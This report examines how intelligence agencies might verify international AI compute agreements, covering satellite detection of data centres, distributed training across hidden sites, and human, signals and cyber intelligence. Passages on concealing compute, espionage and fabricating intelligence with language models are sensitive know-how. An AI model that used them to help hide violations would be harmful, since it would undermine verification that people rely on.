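# Intelligence agencies as verifiers of AI compute agreements

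## What would an AI compute agreement need checked, and what could intelligence agencies check?

An AI compute agreement is a pact in which states promise to limit, or at least report, the largest uses of computing power for AI. None is in force in December 2026. Researchers have spent several years working out how one might function, and they keep meeting the same difficulty. A government that holds back its own AI projects will want to know that its rival is holding back too, and the rival may have both a motive to cheat and the means to hide it. Governments faced the same problem with missiles, nuclear material and chemical weapons, and they relied partly on inspectors and partly on their own intelligence agencies.

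### Chips, data centres and thresholds

AI compute means the specialised chips that developers use to train and run large AI models, and the processing those chips do. The best-known chip is Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. Faster chips now exist, but analysts still measure a mixed stock of chips in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s with the same processing power. Developers train a model by passing huge amounts of text and other data through it while a program adjusts the model's internal numbers. A training run is one such effort from start to finish. A big run needs thousands of chips working together, usually in a data centre, a building that supplies them with electricity, cooling and fast connections.

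Nvidia rates a server that holds eight H100 chips at a little over 10 kilowatts, so 10,000 chips need 1,250 servers and at most about 13 megawatts, before cooling. In round numbers, 10,000 H100s draw 10 megawatts, about as much as 8,000 American homes. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper written mostly at the RAND think tank, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) put frontier development well past that size, near hundreds of thousands of chips by early 2025.

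A compute threshold is the amount of computing above which an agreement's limits or reporting duties apply. Some domestic laws already use such thresholds. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations (an operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication), and its developer then has extra duties. An H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second at best, and developers might get 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 10,000 of them would reach 10^25 operations in about a month. A threshold in operations therefore implies how many chips a cheat would need, and for how long.

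Baker and colleagues define "large-scale" computing more loosely, as computing that takes thousands of high-end chips several months. They count chips in many places as one cluster if a single entity controls them all. They don't tie the definition to today's best chip, because chips that count as industrial equipment now may later be in home computers. A much lower threshold would require inspecting small computer rooms and perhaps consumer hardware. But they acknowledge that a high threshold could miss dangerous models, since nobody has shown that a powerful model must run on a large scale to be dangerous.

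### Declared and undeclared computing

Baker and colleagues imagine a "Prover" that declares its large-scale computing and then tries to show that it is following the rules, and a "Verifier" that checks. The Verifier uses compute accounting, trying to match all large-scale computing to some permitted activity. Electricity accounting would be harder to interpret because so many other things use electricity.

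The checking falls into two tasks. The first is to confirm that declared computing is what the party says it is. The Verifier has to establish that the models and outputs were produced as claimed and that they meet the rules' requirements, such as passing a safety test. If a party reports that it trained a model on certain data with certain code, the Verifier might have a trusted computer repeat samples of the work and check whether the results match.

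The other task is to confirm that there is no large-scale undeclared computing. This could happen in known data centres, where some chips may be doing work that the party left out of its report. It could also happen on hidden compute, meaning AI chips or data centres that the party should have declared but did not, whether in one secret building or spread across many small rooms.

A regime is about as strong as its weakest check, because a sensible cheat goes where the chance of getting caught is lowest. Suppose inspectors would catch 95% of frauds at declared sites, while a hidden data centre had only a 30% chance of discovery. The cheat builds the hidden data centre, and the regime's real detection rate is 30%, however good the work at the declared sites. (Baker and colleagues add that a cheat could also split the violation, hiding a little in each place, and this rule of thumb ignores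 that.)

Intelligence matters most for hidden compute. At a declared site, the Verifier knows the address and the party has agreed to let inspectors in. Inspectors can install power meters or devices that record the traffic between chips, and if the party refuses, the refusal counts against it, as it does in nuclear safeguards. Inspectors can't do any of this at an unreported building until somebody learns that it exists, and the state that built it is doing its best to prevent that.

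A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, so an agreement could count chips as they leave the production line and look for the ones that go missing. This would leave far fewer chips to search for, but someone would still have to look for the rest, because millions of chips are already in circulation, smugglers move some of them across borders, and a state with its own chip factories could under-report its output.

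Baker and colleagues list national intelligence as one of six "layers" of verification. Three of the layers are technical: security features inside chips, devices that tap the connections between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of intelligence agencies. They say each layer should contribute something to every part of the checking, so they do not reserve intelligence for hidden sites. They note that intelligence work has a long track record and that, unlike with the technical layers, a state may be able to do it without the other side's consent. But they also consider it more adversarial, harder for third parties to verify, and of "unclear effectiveness".

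The study sets out research problems for the three technical layers but none for the three that depend on people, partly because it was unclassified. It also predicts that the technical layers will remain open to evasion until engineers make substantial progress, while the human layers need little preparation. An agreement signed soon would therefore rely most on the human layers, which the public literature has examined least.

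### What agencies collect, and what they could do with it

Intelligence agencies sort their work by where the information comes from. Human intelligence comes from people, such as recruited agents and defectors. Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and other electronic emissions. Cyber intelligence comes from secretly entering computer systems. Imagery intelligence comes from pictures, including thermal images, mostly taken by satellites. Open-source intelligence comes from openly available material, such as company filings and planning applications.

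Treaties use the term "national technical means" for a state's own monitoring tools, mainly satellites, that it operates without the other side's help. The term does not cover spies. Baker and colleagues draw a similar line, placing human, cyber and signals work in their intelligence layer and treating satellite images and open sources as less robust supplements.

The same piece of information can serve three purposes, and each asks something different of it.

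The loosest is first warning, when an agency hears that something may be going on before anyone else suspects it. For example, an engineer might mention a delivery of servers to an undeclared site. The report can be vague or wrong, because a false alarm wastes little more than some analysts' time as long as the government keeps it to itself.

A tip-off is a lead that an agency passes to inspectors so they can look for their own evidence. It has to be more exact than a warning, because inspectors need a place small enough to search, such as a building rather than a province. If an agreement allows challenge inspections (short-notice visits to a suspected site at another party's request), a bad tip-off publicly embarrasses the state that asked. Tip-offs are attractive because the inspectors' findings become the evidence, so the agency may be able to keep its source secret.

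In an independent check, an agency estimates how much compute a party has and compares that with the party's declaration, without needing any prior suspicion. Suppose a party declares 200,000 H100-equivalents at five sites. If the agency's estimate, based on shipments and power use, is between 190,000 and 230,000, the declaration looks plausible. If the estimate is 300,000, a third of the estimated stock is undeclared. This is the most demanding use of intelligence because the agency needs a picture of the whole stock and a realistic margin of error, whereas a warning can come from one lucky report. It is also the one use that can provide reassurance, but only to the extent that the agency would have noticed undeclared compute.

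### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The United States and China, which any serious agreement would have to include, have so far only agreed to talk. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent presented this as a communication channel, not a treaty, and American officials kept chip export controls out of the talks (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

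Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington followed within days. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua reported in *Urgent* (2026). The White House announced much the same in a fact sheet, quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), but called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The channel was also short on detail. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the text defined an "incident" and who would be at each end of the channel.

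Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Trump told the leaders there that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, while Xi said the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Trump also told Fox News that both men wanted moderate rules for safety. Bessent afterwards described an understanding that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included it. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work. Such a promise would be very hard to verify anyway, because a satellite can count cooling units on a roof but can't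 show how officers use software inside a command post.

The two governments scheduled the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, and CNA expected Trump and Xi to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Meanwhile, Washington kept restricting chips on its own. A rule that took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting requires licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because Chinese firms had been using such chips through data centres in third countries. Companies based in the United States are exempt. China has never accepted these controls, which are the nearest thing to a compute limit now operating between the two powers, and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

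The two countries have no binding limit on compute and no body to verify one. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told AFP before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### What the proposals would limit

The existing proposals come from researchers and campaigners, and they differ widely in what they would forbid. One of the strictest is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025 by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, restrict some kinds of AI research, and require monitoring of every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre,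 would cap training at 10^27 operations, a thousand times higher, and separately cap how fast a system may compute while it runs.

Baker and colleagues list rules that states might want to verify, though they don't propose a treaty. One rule would halt the development or wide release of a model while it poses unmanageable risks. Others would require regular safety tests, make developers disclose their largest models, or restrict models specialised for military purposes. These rules apply to models, and a Verifier would count compute to find out which models exist. The American notification proposal of September, by comparison, would not impose any limits.

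The level of the compute ceiling greatly affects an intelligence agency's chance of detecting a violation. On the same assumptions as before, a cheater could break Scher and colleagues' ceiling with 100 H100s in a little under ten months, drawing about a tenth of a megawatt, which an ordinary office building can supply. Breaking Aguirre's ceiling in the same time would take 100,000 H100s and about 100 megawatts, the load of a small city. An agency has some chance of spotting the larger cluster by satellite, but to find the smaller one it would probably need a source who had been inside.

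## How small can a hidden AI data centre be and still be seen from outside?

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which the operator has to move out of the building or the chips will fail. A large AI data centre produces so much heat that its cooling equipment extends onto the roof or into rows beside the walls. Satellites can photograph this equipment, so analysts look for it first.

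Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the group finds and measures data centres from public sources. Its analysts look for cooling units, backup generators and a substation together, because warehouses and factories rarely have all three. Cooling units are usually rectangular boxes with fans on top. Backup generators, mostly diesel, stand in a row along the building. The substation, a yard of transformers that connects the site to the grid, sits nearby.

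Generators and substations are less dependable signs than cooling equipment. Some sites have far less backup capacity than they need at full load. A substation may serve somebody else, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, and in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates operators often put substations indoors. The amount of cooling also grows with the power the chips use, so it can help estimate a site's power use as well as reveal the site. Most of these features are visible in images where each pixel covers 50 centimetres of ground, though the small fans on some chillers need 30 centimetres or better.

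Satellite images are better at showing construction than daily operation. The Emirati company Khazna announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman were complete, but an image from 3 April shows that builders hadn't finished the foundations. Once a building is complete, analysts must rely on smaller clues. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, about a campus in Inner Mongolia, treats the coloured smears that spinning fans leave in an image, water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside as signs that a building is running.

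Thermal cameras can show a data centre's heat directly. SatVu (2025), a British company that sells thermal images, published one of a bitcoin-mining data centre in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 metres, in which warm cooling systems and substations stand out. An analyst can tell from such an image that a site is working, but not from heat alone that its chips are for AI, because the chips in a bitcoin mine also run hot.

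Electricity records have a similar weakness. Most commercial buildings use less power at night, while a data centre draws about the same amount around the clock. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and bitcoin mines do too. A foreign agency would also need the utility's records, which the suspected state controls. Those records may be incomplete for innocent reasons, since some American developers build their own power plants because the grid can't supply them fast enough (CBS News, *Data centers are changing America's landscape, report says*).

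### From fans to chips

Epoch AI's analysts turn a photograph into an estimate of computing power in a few steps. They identify the type of cooling unit, count the units, and measure features such as the number and width of the fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, then gives the heat that each unit can remove. Two formulas do the rest:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

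Number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip, including its share of the server and network

IT power is the power the computing equipment uses. The cooling overhead corrects for the heat the cooling plant also removes from lights and power supplies.

At one building of Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, close to the figure of about 212 megawatts calculated from the cooling water flow listed in a permit document. Epoch AI assumes that a Google site's total power draw at its peak is 1.2 times its IT power. The cooling capacity should lie between the IT power and the total, so the computers in the building can draw between 175 and 210 megawatts. Epoch AI also assumes that an H100 and its supporting equipment need about 1.45 kilowatts, so the building could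 power some 120,000 to 145,000 H100s.

Google uses its own chips at its Omaha site, but a photograph of the roof doesn't show which ones. Epoch AI infers the type from who owns the site and when it opened. The type of chip greatly affects how much computing power a site gets from each megawatt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the site at 237 megawatts and 199,000 H100-equivalents, or about 840 per megawatt. Horinger, which uses Huawei's less efficient chips, has an estimated 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 480 per megawatt. An analyst who finds a secret building may not know its owner, and would then have to guess the chip type.

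Product specifications suggest that a site's true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate. Epoch AI has seen smaller errors in practice. Where it had another figure to compare with, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure, and the group expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4. But it adjusted the model partly to fit those same sites, so the comparison probably understates the error. Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. When the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they got 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centre, which can hold tens of thousands of AI chips, has no obvious fans outside.

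An estimate that is off by a factor of two can still show that a site is large. If the estimate is 100,000 H100-equivalents, the site is large whether the true figure is 50,000 or 200,000. Such an estimate isn't accurate enough to confirm a party's declaration to within 10%, which inspectors could do with meters on site.

Epoch AI also has leads that an agency hunting a secret site wouldn't have. It usually learns of a data centre from news reports, company announcements or permits, and then looks for it in images. After *The New York Times* reported that Amazon was building in Mississippi, Epoch AI's analysts searched satellite pictures of Madison County, found a large area of cleared land, and matched the buildings to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Even with such leads, its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute (plausible range 30% to 79%), by its own estimate of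 3 December 2026. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could reliably pick out even very large data centres without knowing roughly where to look.

### What disappears as the site shrinks

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Dutch non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, asked what an outside observer could recognise at data centres of four sizes. They give each site's power assuming it uses chips about as efficient as the H100.

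| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling outside the building | Without concealment | With concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 100 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants in great numbers | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but possible |
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Mostly detectable | An observer can't rule it out |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as at a hospital or hotel | Much harder to detect | Harder still |
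| 100 | about 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No distinguishing sign | No distinguishing sign |

Visibility from outside changes most between 10,000 and 1,000 H100s. A building for 10,000 H100s need only cover about 2,000 square metres, but it has to get rid of 10 megawatts of heat. Engineers normally do that with cooling towers or large water-cooled plants, which are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual enough to justify a closer look.

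At 1 megawatt, a data centre no longer looks unusual, because manufacturers' standard designs for that size use air-cooled chillers, as do supermarkets and mid-size offices. A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container and needs the kind of air-conditioning found on 43% of American commercial buildings. Sharper pictures don't help much, because the chillers look ordinary even in detail. Koopmanschap and Barten apply the same reasoning to drones and aircraft, which can photograph a building from the side in centimetre detail but need access to the other state's airspace.

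There are also many more places to check at smaller sizes. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which they think is probably too low, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. In the United States alone, millions of ordinary commercial customers use as much power as a 100-chip site.

These thresholds are in megawatts, but an agreement would limit compute, and the amount of compute per megawatt keeps changing. A site with 10 megawatts of IT power holds about 4,800 H100-equivalents at Horinger's present ratio and 8,400 at Omaha's. Epoch AI projects that Omaha will reach 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts in 2028, and at that ratio 10 megawatts would hold about 23,000. A site that is barely visible today could do several times more computing in a few years without looking any different.

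### The test behind the 10-megawatt figure

The argument from cooling towers rests on engineering logic, while the direct evidence comes from a single test of *Data Center Classifier*, a program that the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

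Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many large sites the program recognised, and a perfect score means much less on five sites than on two hundred. They also don't give the number of false alarms, so readers can't tell how many factories and hospitals the program would flag if an agency ran it over a whole country.

The four misses don't locate the limit very well. They were the only sites in the sample below 10 megawatts, and none was larger than 3.2 megawatts, so the real limit could be anywhere between those two sizes. It could even be lower, because a program that normally caught half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about one time in sixteen. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on one open analysis and that more effort might reveal smaller sites. The test does show that outsiders with ordinary images can recognise some data centres of 10 megawatts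 or more when nobody is hiding them.

A government that wanted to hide a data centre would behave differently from the owners in that sample. Concealment takes money and time, and it makes a site of any size harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents are possible, though the larger ones would be difficult to hide. They put the upper limit for a single hidden cluster at roughly a million chips, the number that researchers can't trace to any owner. They give no probabilities for any of this and call active concealment under-investigated.

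### Many small sites in place of one large one

A state might not need a large building to cheat. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argued that a verifier should concentrate on tracking chips and not rely on finding data centres. They thought a state that already had the chips could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 H100s, which needs about 6 megawatts. Twenty such clusters, linked together, would have 100,000 chips. If splitting the work this way made a training run 30% more expensive (their illustrative figure), a determined government could easily afford it.

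Scher and Thiergart still wanted verifiers to watch construction, but they had two further reasons to expect chip tracking to be more reliable. More than 80% of the electricity that data centres used at the time went to work other than AI, so a search for buildings would turn up mostly irrelevant ones, some of them running classified government networks. Also, fewer than 20 factories made the chips.

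Their argument depends on whether developers can train one model across many sites. In ordinary training, the chips must exchange enormous amounts of data after every step, so developers pack them into one building. Google has trained a Gemini model across several data centres, but it linked them with its own very fast network. Newer methods work over slower links. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then the sites average their changes and continue from the result. If they share updates once every 500 steps, they need about a five-hundredth of the communication.

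Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) observe in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that policy discussions often confuse distributed training with decentralised training. In distributed training, a developer spreads the work over several clusters, while in decentralised training, a community of contributors pools its own machines. A government hiding a project would be doing distributed training, but much of the public evidence is about decentralised training.

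That evidence doesn't suggest that small sites will soon catch up. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest decentralised runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest ordinary ones. Their compute had been growing 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for the frontier, so they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch AI thought the technical obstacles were manageable but doubted that volunteers and small companies could gather enough chips. A state that already owns the chips doesn't have that problem, so Epoch AI's doubts should give a verifier little reassurance.

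Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, analysed the harder case of a well-funded developer using ordinary internet connections to link many very small sites, each below the 16 H100-equivalents at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would require registration. Rahman found that the developer could still exceed every ceiling examined. Hardware to pass 10^24 operations, the draft treaty's own ceiling, would cost a few million dollars, and the trained model would lose little quality. Passing 10^26 would cost billions, partly because the copies of the model at different sites drift apart between updates, which wastes some of the work. Even then, the result would only be about as good as a model trained with a fifth of that computing in one place, because the sites' limited memory would keep the model too small to benefit fully from so much training.

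These results come from a simulation that extrapolates well beyond any run yet carried out. Rahman thinks the extrapolations are mostly pessimistic about the cheat's chances. Some real evidence also supports them: in Covenant-72B, a 2026 run over the internet, the machines spent about 95% of their time computing rather than waiting for data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if methods like these keep improving, the largest training runs could become harder to detect physically within a decade.

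Splitting a project across more sites gives an agency more chances to notice it. If an agency has a 5% chance of noticing each site, and the chances are independent, it has a 64% chance of noticing at least one of twenty. With thousands of sites, even a tiny chance at each would add up. But finding one site doesn't expose the project. Rahman notes that a regulator might be unable to prove that a single small cluster was part of a larger run. Monitoring heat and power would be of little use against sites this small, so Rahman recommends chip tracking, whistleblowers and forensic accounting, plus a registration rule that also counts the memory attached to the chips.

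### What secret satellites might add

All of these estimates are based on public or commercial images, and intelligence agencies have better ones. In 2019 Donald Trump posted a photograph of a damaged Iranian launch pad that outside analysts judged sharper than any commercial satellite image available then. The agencies can also photograph a place more often than most customers could afford to, and combine the pictures with other secret information.

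Sharper pictures alone probably wouldn't lower the limit much, because below a few megawatts the equipment itself is ordinary, as Koopmanschap and Barten say about aircraft. Frequent pictures may help more, since a site is most conspicuous during construction and an archive lets analysts look back at a building after somebody has mentioned it. Heat and radar sensors might also help. The Federation of American Scientists names both as subjects for further research, and commercial thermal images now have a resolution of 3.5 metres. Sensors on the ground can pick up vibration from cooling machinery, even from underground, but someone has to place them near the building, so they are useful only for checking a site that is already under suspicion.

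Outsiders can't say how much all this lowers the limit. Governments classify the performance of their satellites because anyone who knew it would know what to hide, and they seldom announce what they have found. An agency could partly measure the limit by having analysts search blind for data centres in its own country, where it can check the results. It would still be unsure how small a data centre it could find if a rival were trying to hide it.

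## What could human sources, intercepted messages and hacking reveal?

A satellite analyst may not recognize a data center in a plain building with ordinary chillers, but the electricians who wired it know how much power it draws, and the engineers who work there know what it does. Agencies get this information by recruiting people, intercepting their messages or hacking their computers. They want to know whether a site exists, what runs on it and who ordered it, but one source can rarely answer all three questions. For example, an electrician may not know what the chips are for, and the official who signed the order may not know the address.

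### Recruiting people

Case officers, the intelligence staff who recruit and handle secret sources, could start with the people who build and equip hidden data centres. Builders, electricians, cooling engineers or whoever delivers the servers could tell an agency that a site exists. Hiding a site tends to increase the number of people involved. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that puts a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites, and then has to hire one of the few companies that know how to do that. Burying a data centre or disguising it as another kind of building would probably also take more people than ordinary construction.

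To learn what runs on the chips, an agency would want a source who can read the logs, such as a researcher, engineer or technician. An official, a company executive or an officer in the other side's military could reveal who ordered the work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of tamper-resistant devices that would enforce rules on AI chips, suggests that agencies start with organisations that have a motive to cheat, infiltrate them and find out what they are planning. A source who knew those plans could report a violation before construction began, but governments watch people with that kind of access most closely.

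Some AI researchers may be easier to approach than most people who hold state secrets. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan 2026), an article in the CIA's journal, lists the classic motives for spying as money, ideology, compromise and ego, and adds that many people who work on AI have doubts about it. Mulligan, a RAND researcher who served in the CIA from 2008 to 2014, thinks some of them would be unmoved by an appeal to help the West beat China but might respond to one about making AI safe. This is an experienced guess, because the article is about what case officers should do and makes few claims about what they are doing now.

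Sources also lie. Mulligan notes that agents invent reports because they have lost their access, want more money or secretly work for the other side. Language models make this easier, because an agent can give a model real names, an organisation chart and some past reports, and get back a plausible new report. If the model runs on the agent's own computer, no company sees the request. Agents can also now make convincing fake photographs and documents without an intelligence service's help, which they used to need.

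An agency would first check whether the source really works where they say, and whether the job gives access to what they reported. It would then look for physical evidence. A claim that a building holds 8,000 H100s implies a power load of about 10 megawatts, which an analyst can compare with the cooling equipment in old and new satellite images. Someone inventing the claim could do the same calculation, so a detail that no outsider could have worked out, such as the date of a power failure, is stronger evidence. Confirmation from a second source who doesn't know the first is stronger still.

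The usual defence is to tell few people and watch them. AI Frontiers' 2025 article *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* discusses how to guard a government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at all mental work. It describes sealed buildings with thick walls, armed guards, a ban on phones, and staff who can enter only their own part of the site. Background checks can take months or years. After Edward Snowden leaked secrets from the US National Security Agency in 2013, the agency began requiring two people to approve high-risk tasks and monitoring its staff for unusual behaviour.

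Such measures make hiring harder. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would work at a startup instead. A government that can stop people from resigning would have less trouble with this.

### Intercepting messages

Even a secret project has to order equipment, pay people and report to somebody, and much of that happens by phone, email or bank transfer. Scher and Thiergart suggest aiming communications surveillance at AI developers, data centres and chip producers. They treat payments as a separate lead because covert AI projects are expensive and may leave a trail of purchases. They rate both financial intelligence and human sources as highly feasible in under a year. That rating describes how soon agencies could start, and they could still miss most of what they are looking for. *Verifying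 Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that financial intelligence might also detect chip rentals and hiring.

Intercepts are probably most useful for identifying who ordered a project, since one call can connect a ministry to a contractor. A complaint about a late electrical transformer might also reveal a site. Intercepts are less likely to show what runs on the chips, because engineers who share an office have little reason to describe a training run over the phone.

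Signals intelligence also covers the stray signals that equipment gives off. According to AI Frontiers, specialists could study a facility's power use and electromagnetic emissions for clues about the design of the models inside. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) treats emissions as a separate security problem, alongside staff and computer networks. As with vibration sensors, though, someone generally has to get the monitoring equipment close to the building.

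An intercepted conversation may be fake. Mulligan describes a hypothetical country whose officials make a certain number of valuable phone calls each day, and whose security service uses AI to add ten times as many fake ones. If an agency couldn't tell them apart, only one call in eleven would be real. An intercept records what the callers said but doesn't prove that they exist. A human source might know that a particular call took place without knowing its content, so the two together make a usable report.

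The simpler defence against interception is to send orders by courier instead of electronically. Free software also encrypts messages so well that eavesdroppers usually can't read them, though they may still see who is talking to whom. A project split across many small sites can't rely on couriers so easily, because the sites have to keep exchanging updates to the model, as the research on distributed training shows. Encryption hides what is in those updates but not how much data moves or where it goes. Picking out this traffic would still be hard, since ordinary companies also send large encrypted files between their offices.

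### Breaking into computers

Hacking is the best way to learn what a site is computing, because its training code, job schedules and test results contain the answer. Scher notes that because research is difficult, researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments, which often creates a paper trail. Scher is discussing search warrants, but an intruder could find the same records.

Outsiders could not try Mythos, an Anthropic model. Lohn (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that if China wants to know what Mythos can do, it has to steal it. Lohn was warning about theft, but a government trying to judge whether a rival's unreleased model broke an agreement would be in the same position.

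An agency could learn about a site by hacking its suppliers and contractors instead of the site itself. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposed in 2026 that American agencies target the computer systems of Chinese AI developers, semiconductor companies and IT service providers. It notes that hackers often break into cloud companies and IT contractors because one break-in can give them access to thousands of customers. A supplier's order records could show that a site exists even if the site isn't connected to the internet.

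Computer files are easy to copy and easy to fake. IFP wants American agencies to mislead foreign spies who target US AI companies, and Chinese agencies could do the same. An agency would put more trust in records that several organisations would have had to fake consistently, such as a developer's job schedule, a power company's meter readings and a shipper's invoices. Comparing these records is still only a partial check in a state that controls all three organisations.

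The strongest defence is an air gap, which means no connection between a site's computers and any outside network. Mulligan lists information on air-gapped systems among the things that only human sources may be able to obtain, since someone has to carry it out of the site. Splitting a project up also has a drawback here, because sites that train one model together can't all be air-gapped.

Hacking also carries a risk that photographs don't, because the victim can't easily tell whether an intruder is counting chips or preparing sabotage.

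### How many people does a secret project need?

Baker and colleagues rest the case for intelligence, as for their other human layers, on the difficulty of getting a large group to keep a secret. To show how large the group might be, they counted the names in the contributor lists that developers published with three models. The last two columns below use those counts to work out how likely it is that at least one person talks. If each of *N* people has the same chance *p* of telling a foreign agency in a given year, and their decisions are independent:

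Chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

| Team | Core contributors | All contributors | Chance of a leak if *p* = 0.5% | Chance of a leak if *p* = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 | 76% | 13% |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 | 93% | 23% |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 | over 99% | 47% |
| A small covert team (invented) | – | 20 | 10% | 1% |

Nobody knows the real value of *p*, and the two values used here are only illustrative. But they show that vetting can matter as much as team size. If careful vetting and surveillance make each person ten times less likely to talk, a team the size of GPT-4's is about as safe from leaks as an unvetted team of 28. The calculation also assumes that leaks are independent, which overstates the spies' chances. The same security service watches everyone on the project, so if it can stop one leak, it can probably stop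 others.

Baker and colleagues warn that the three developers defined "contributor" differently. The GPT-4 count leaves out Microsoft, which supplied the computing infrastructure. The lists probably also omit people who build and maintain data centres, work for suppliers or work on products, some of whom could expose a violation. The counts could also be too high for a secret project, because OpenAI and Google were preparing products for millions of customers, and a government that only wanted the model could do without some of that staff. The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers, and Soviet intelligence had sources inside it, but a covert AI project would be far smaller.

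The argument also applies to cheating at declared sites. A state that wanted to defeat the security features in AI chips might need people to find a weakness, tamper with the hardware or replace the design at the factory with a doctored one. One interviewee with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people at a chip company would normally know about a change to an existing design, because it needs several layers of approval and engineers test the finished chips for anomalies.

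Unlike a whistleblower, an intelligence agency's source doesn't need to know that something breaks the rules. The source can simply mention 3,000 servers in a converted factory, and the agency can check whether anyone declared them, without the inspected state's consent. To help whistleblowers recognise violations, Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has declared. They also want regular meetings between staff and verifiers. The inspected state would have to allow both measures.

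Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of intelligence unclear, for much the same reason that the table is inconclusive. A violator might limit the work to a small group that it has vetted and keeps under surveillance, and outsiders don't know how well agencies penetrate such groups. The agencies know more, but they don't publish their success rates.

### What automation changes

The contributor lists date from 2023 and 2024, and AI now does a growing share of AI research. IFP cites leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic who expect this research to be fully automated by 2028. Baker and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that automation could shrink the staff and weaken every method that depends on people.

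*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical researcher on a secret North Korean project who can't leave the site, takes frequent lie-detector tests and has every conversation monitored. The essay suggests that many autocracies would like to treat whole workforces this way, but that doing so is expensive and ruins productivity. With AI workers it would be cheap, because operators can record everything an AI system reads and writes, wipe its memory and keep it in the building. A handful of scientists could direct thousands of AI workers, while other AI systems watched the scientists for signs of disloyalty.

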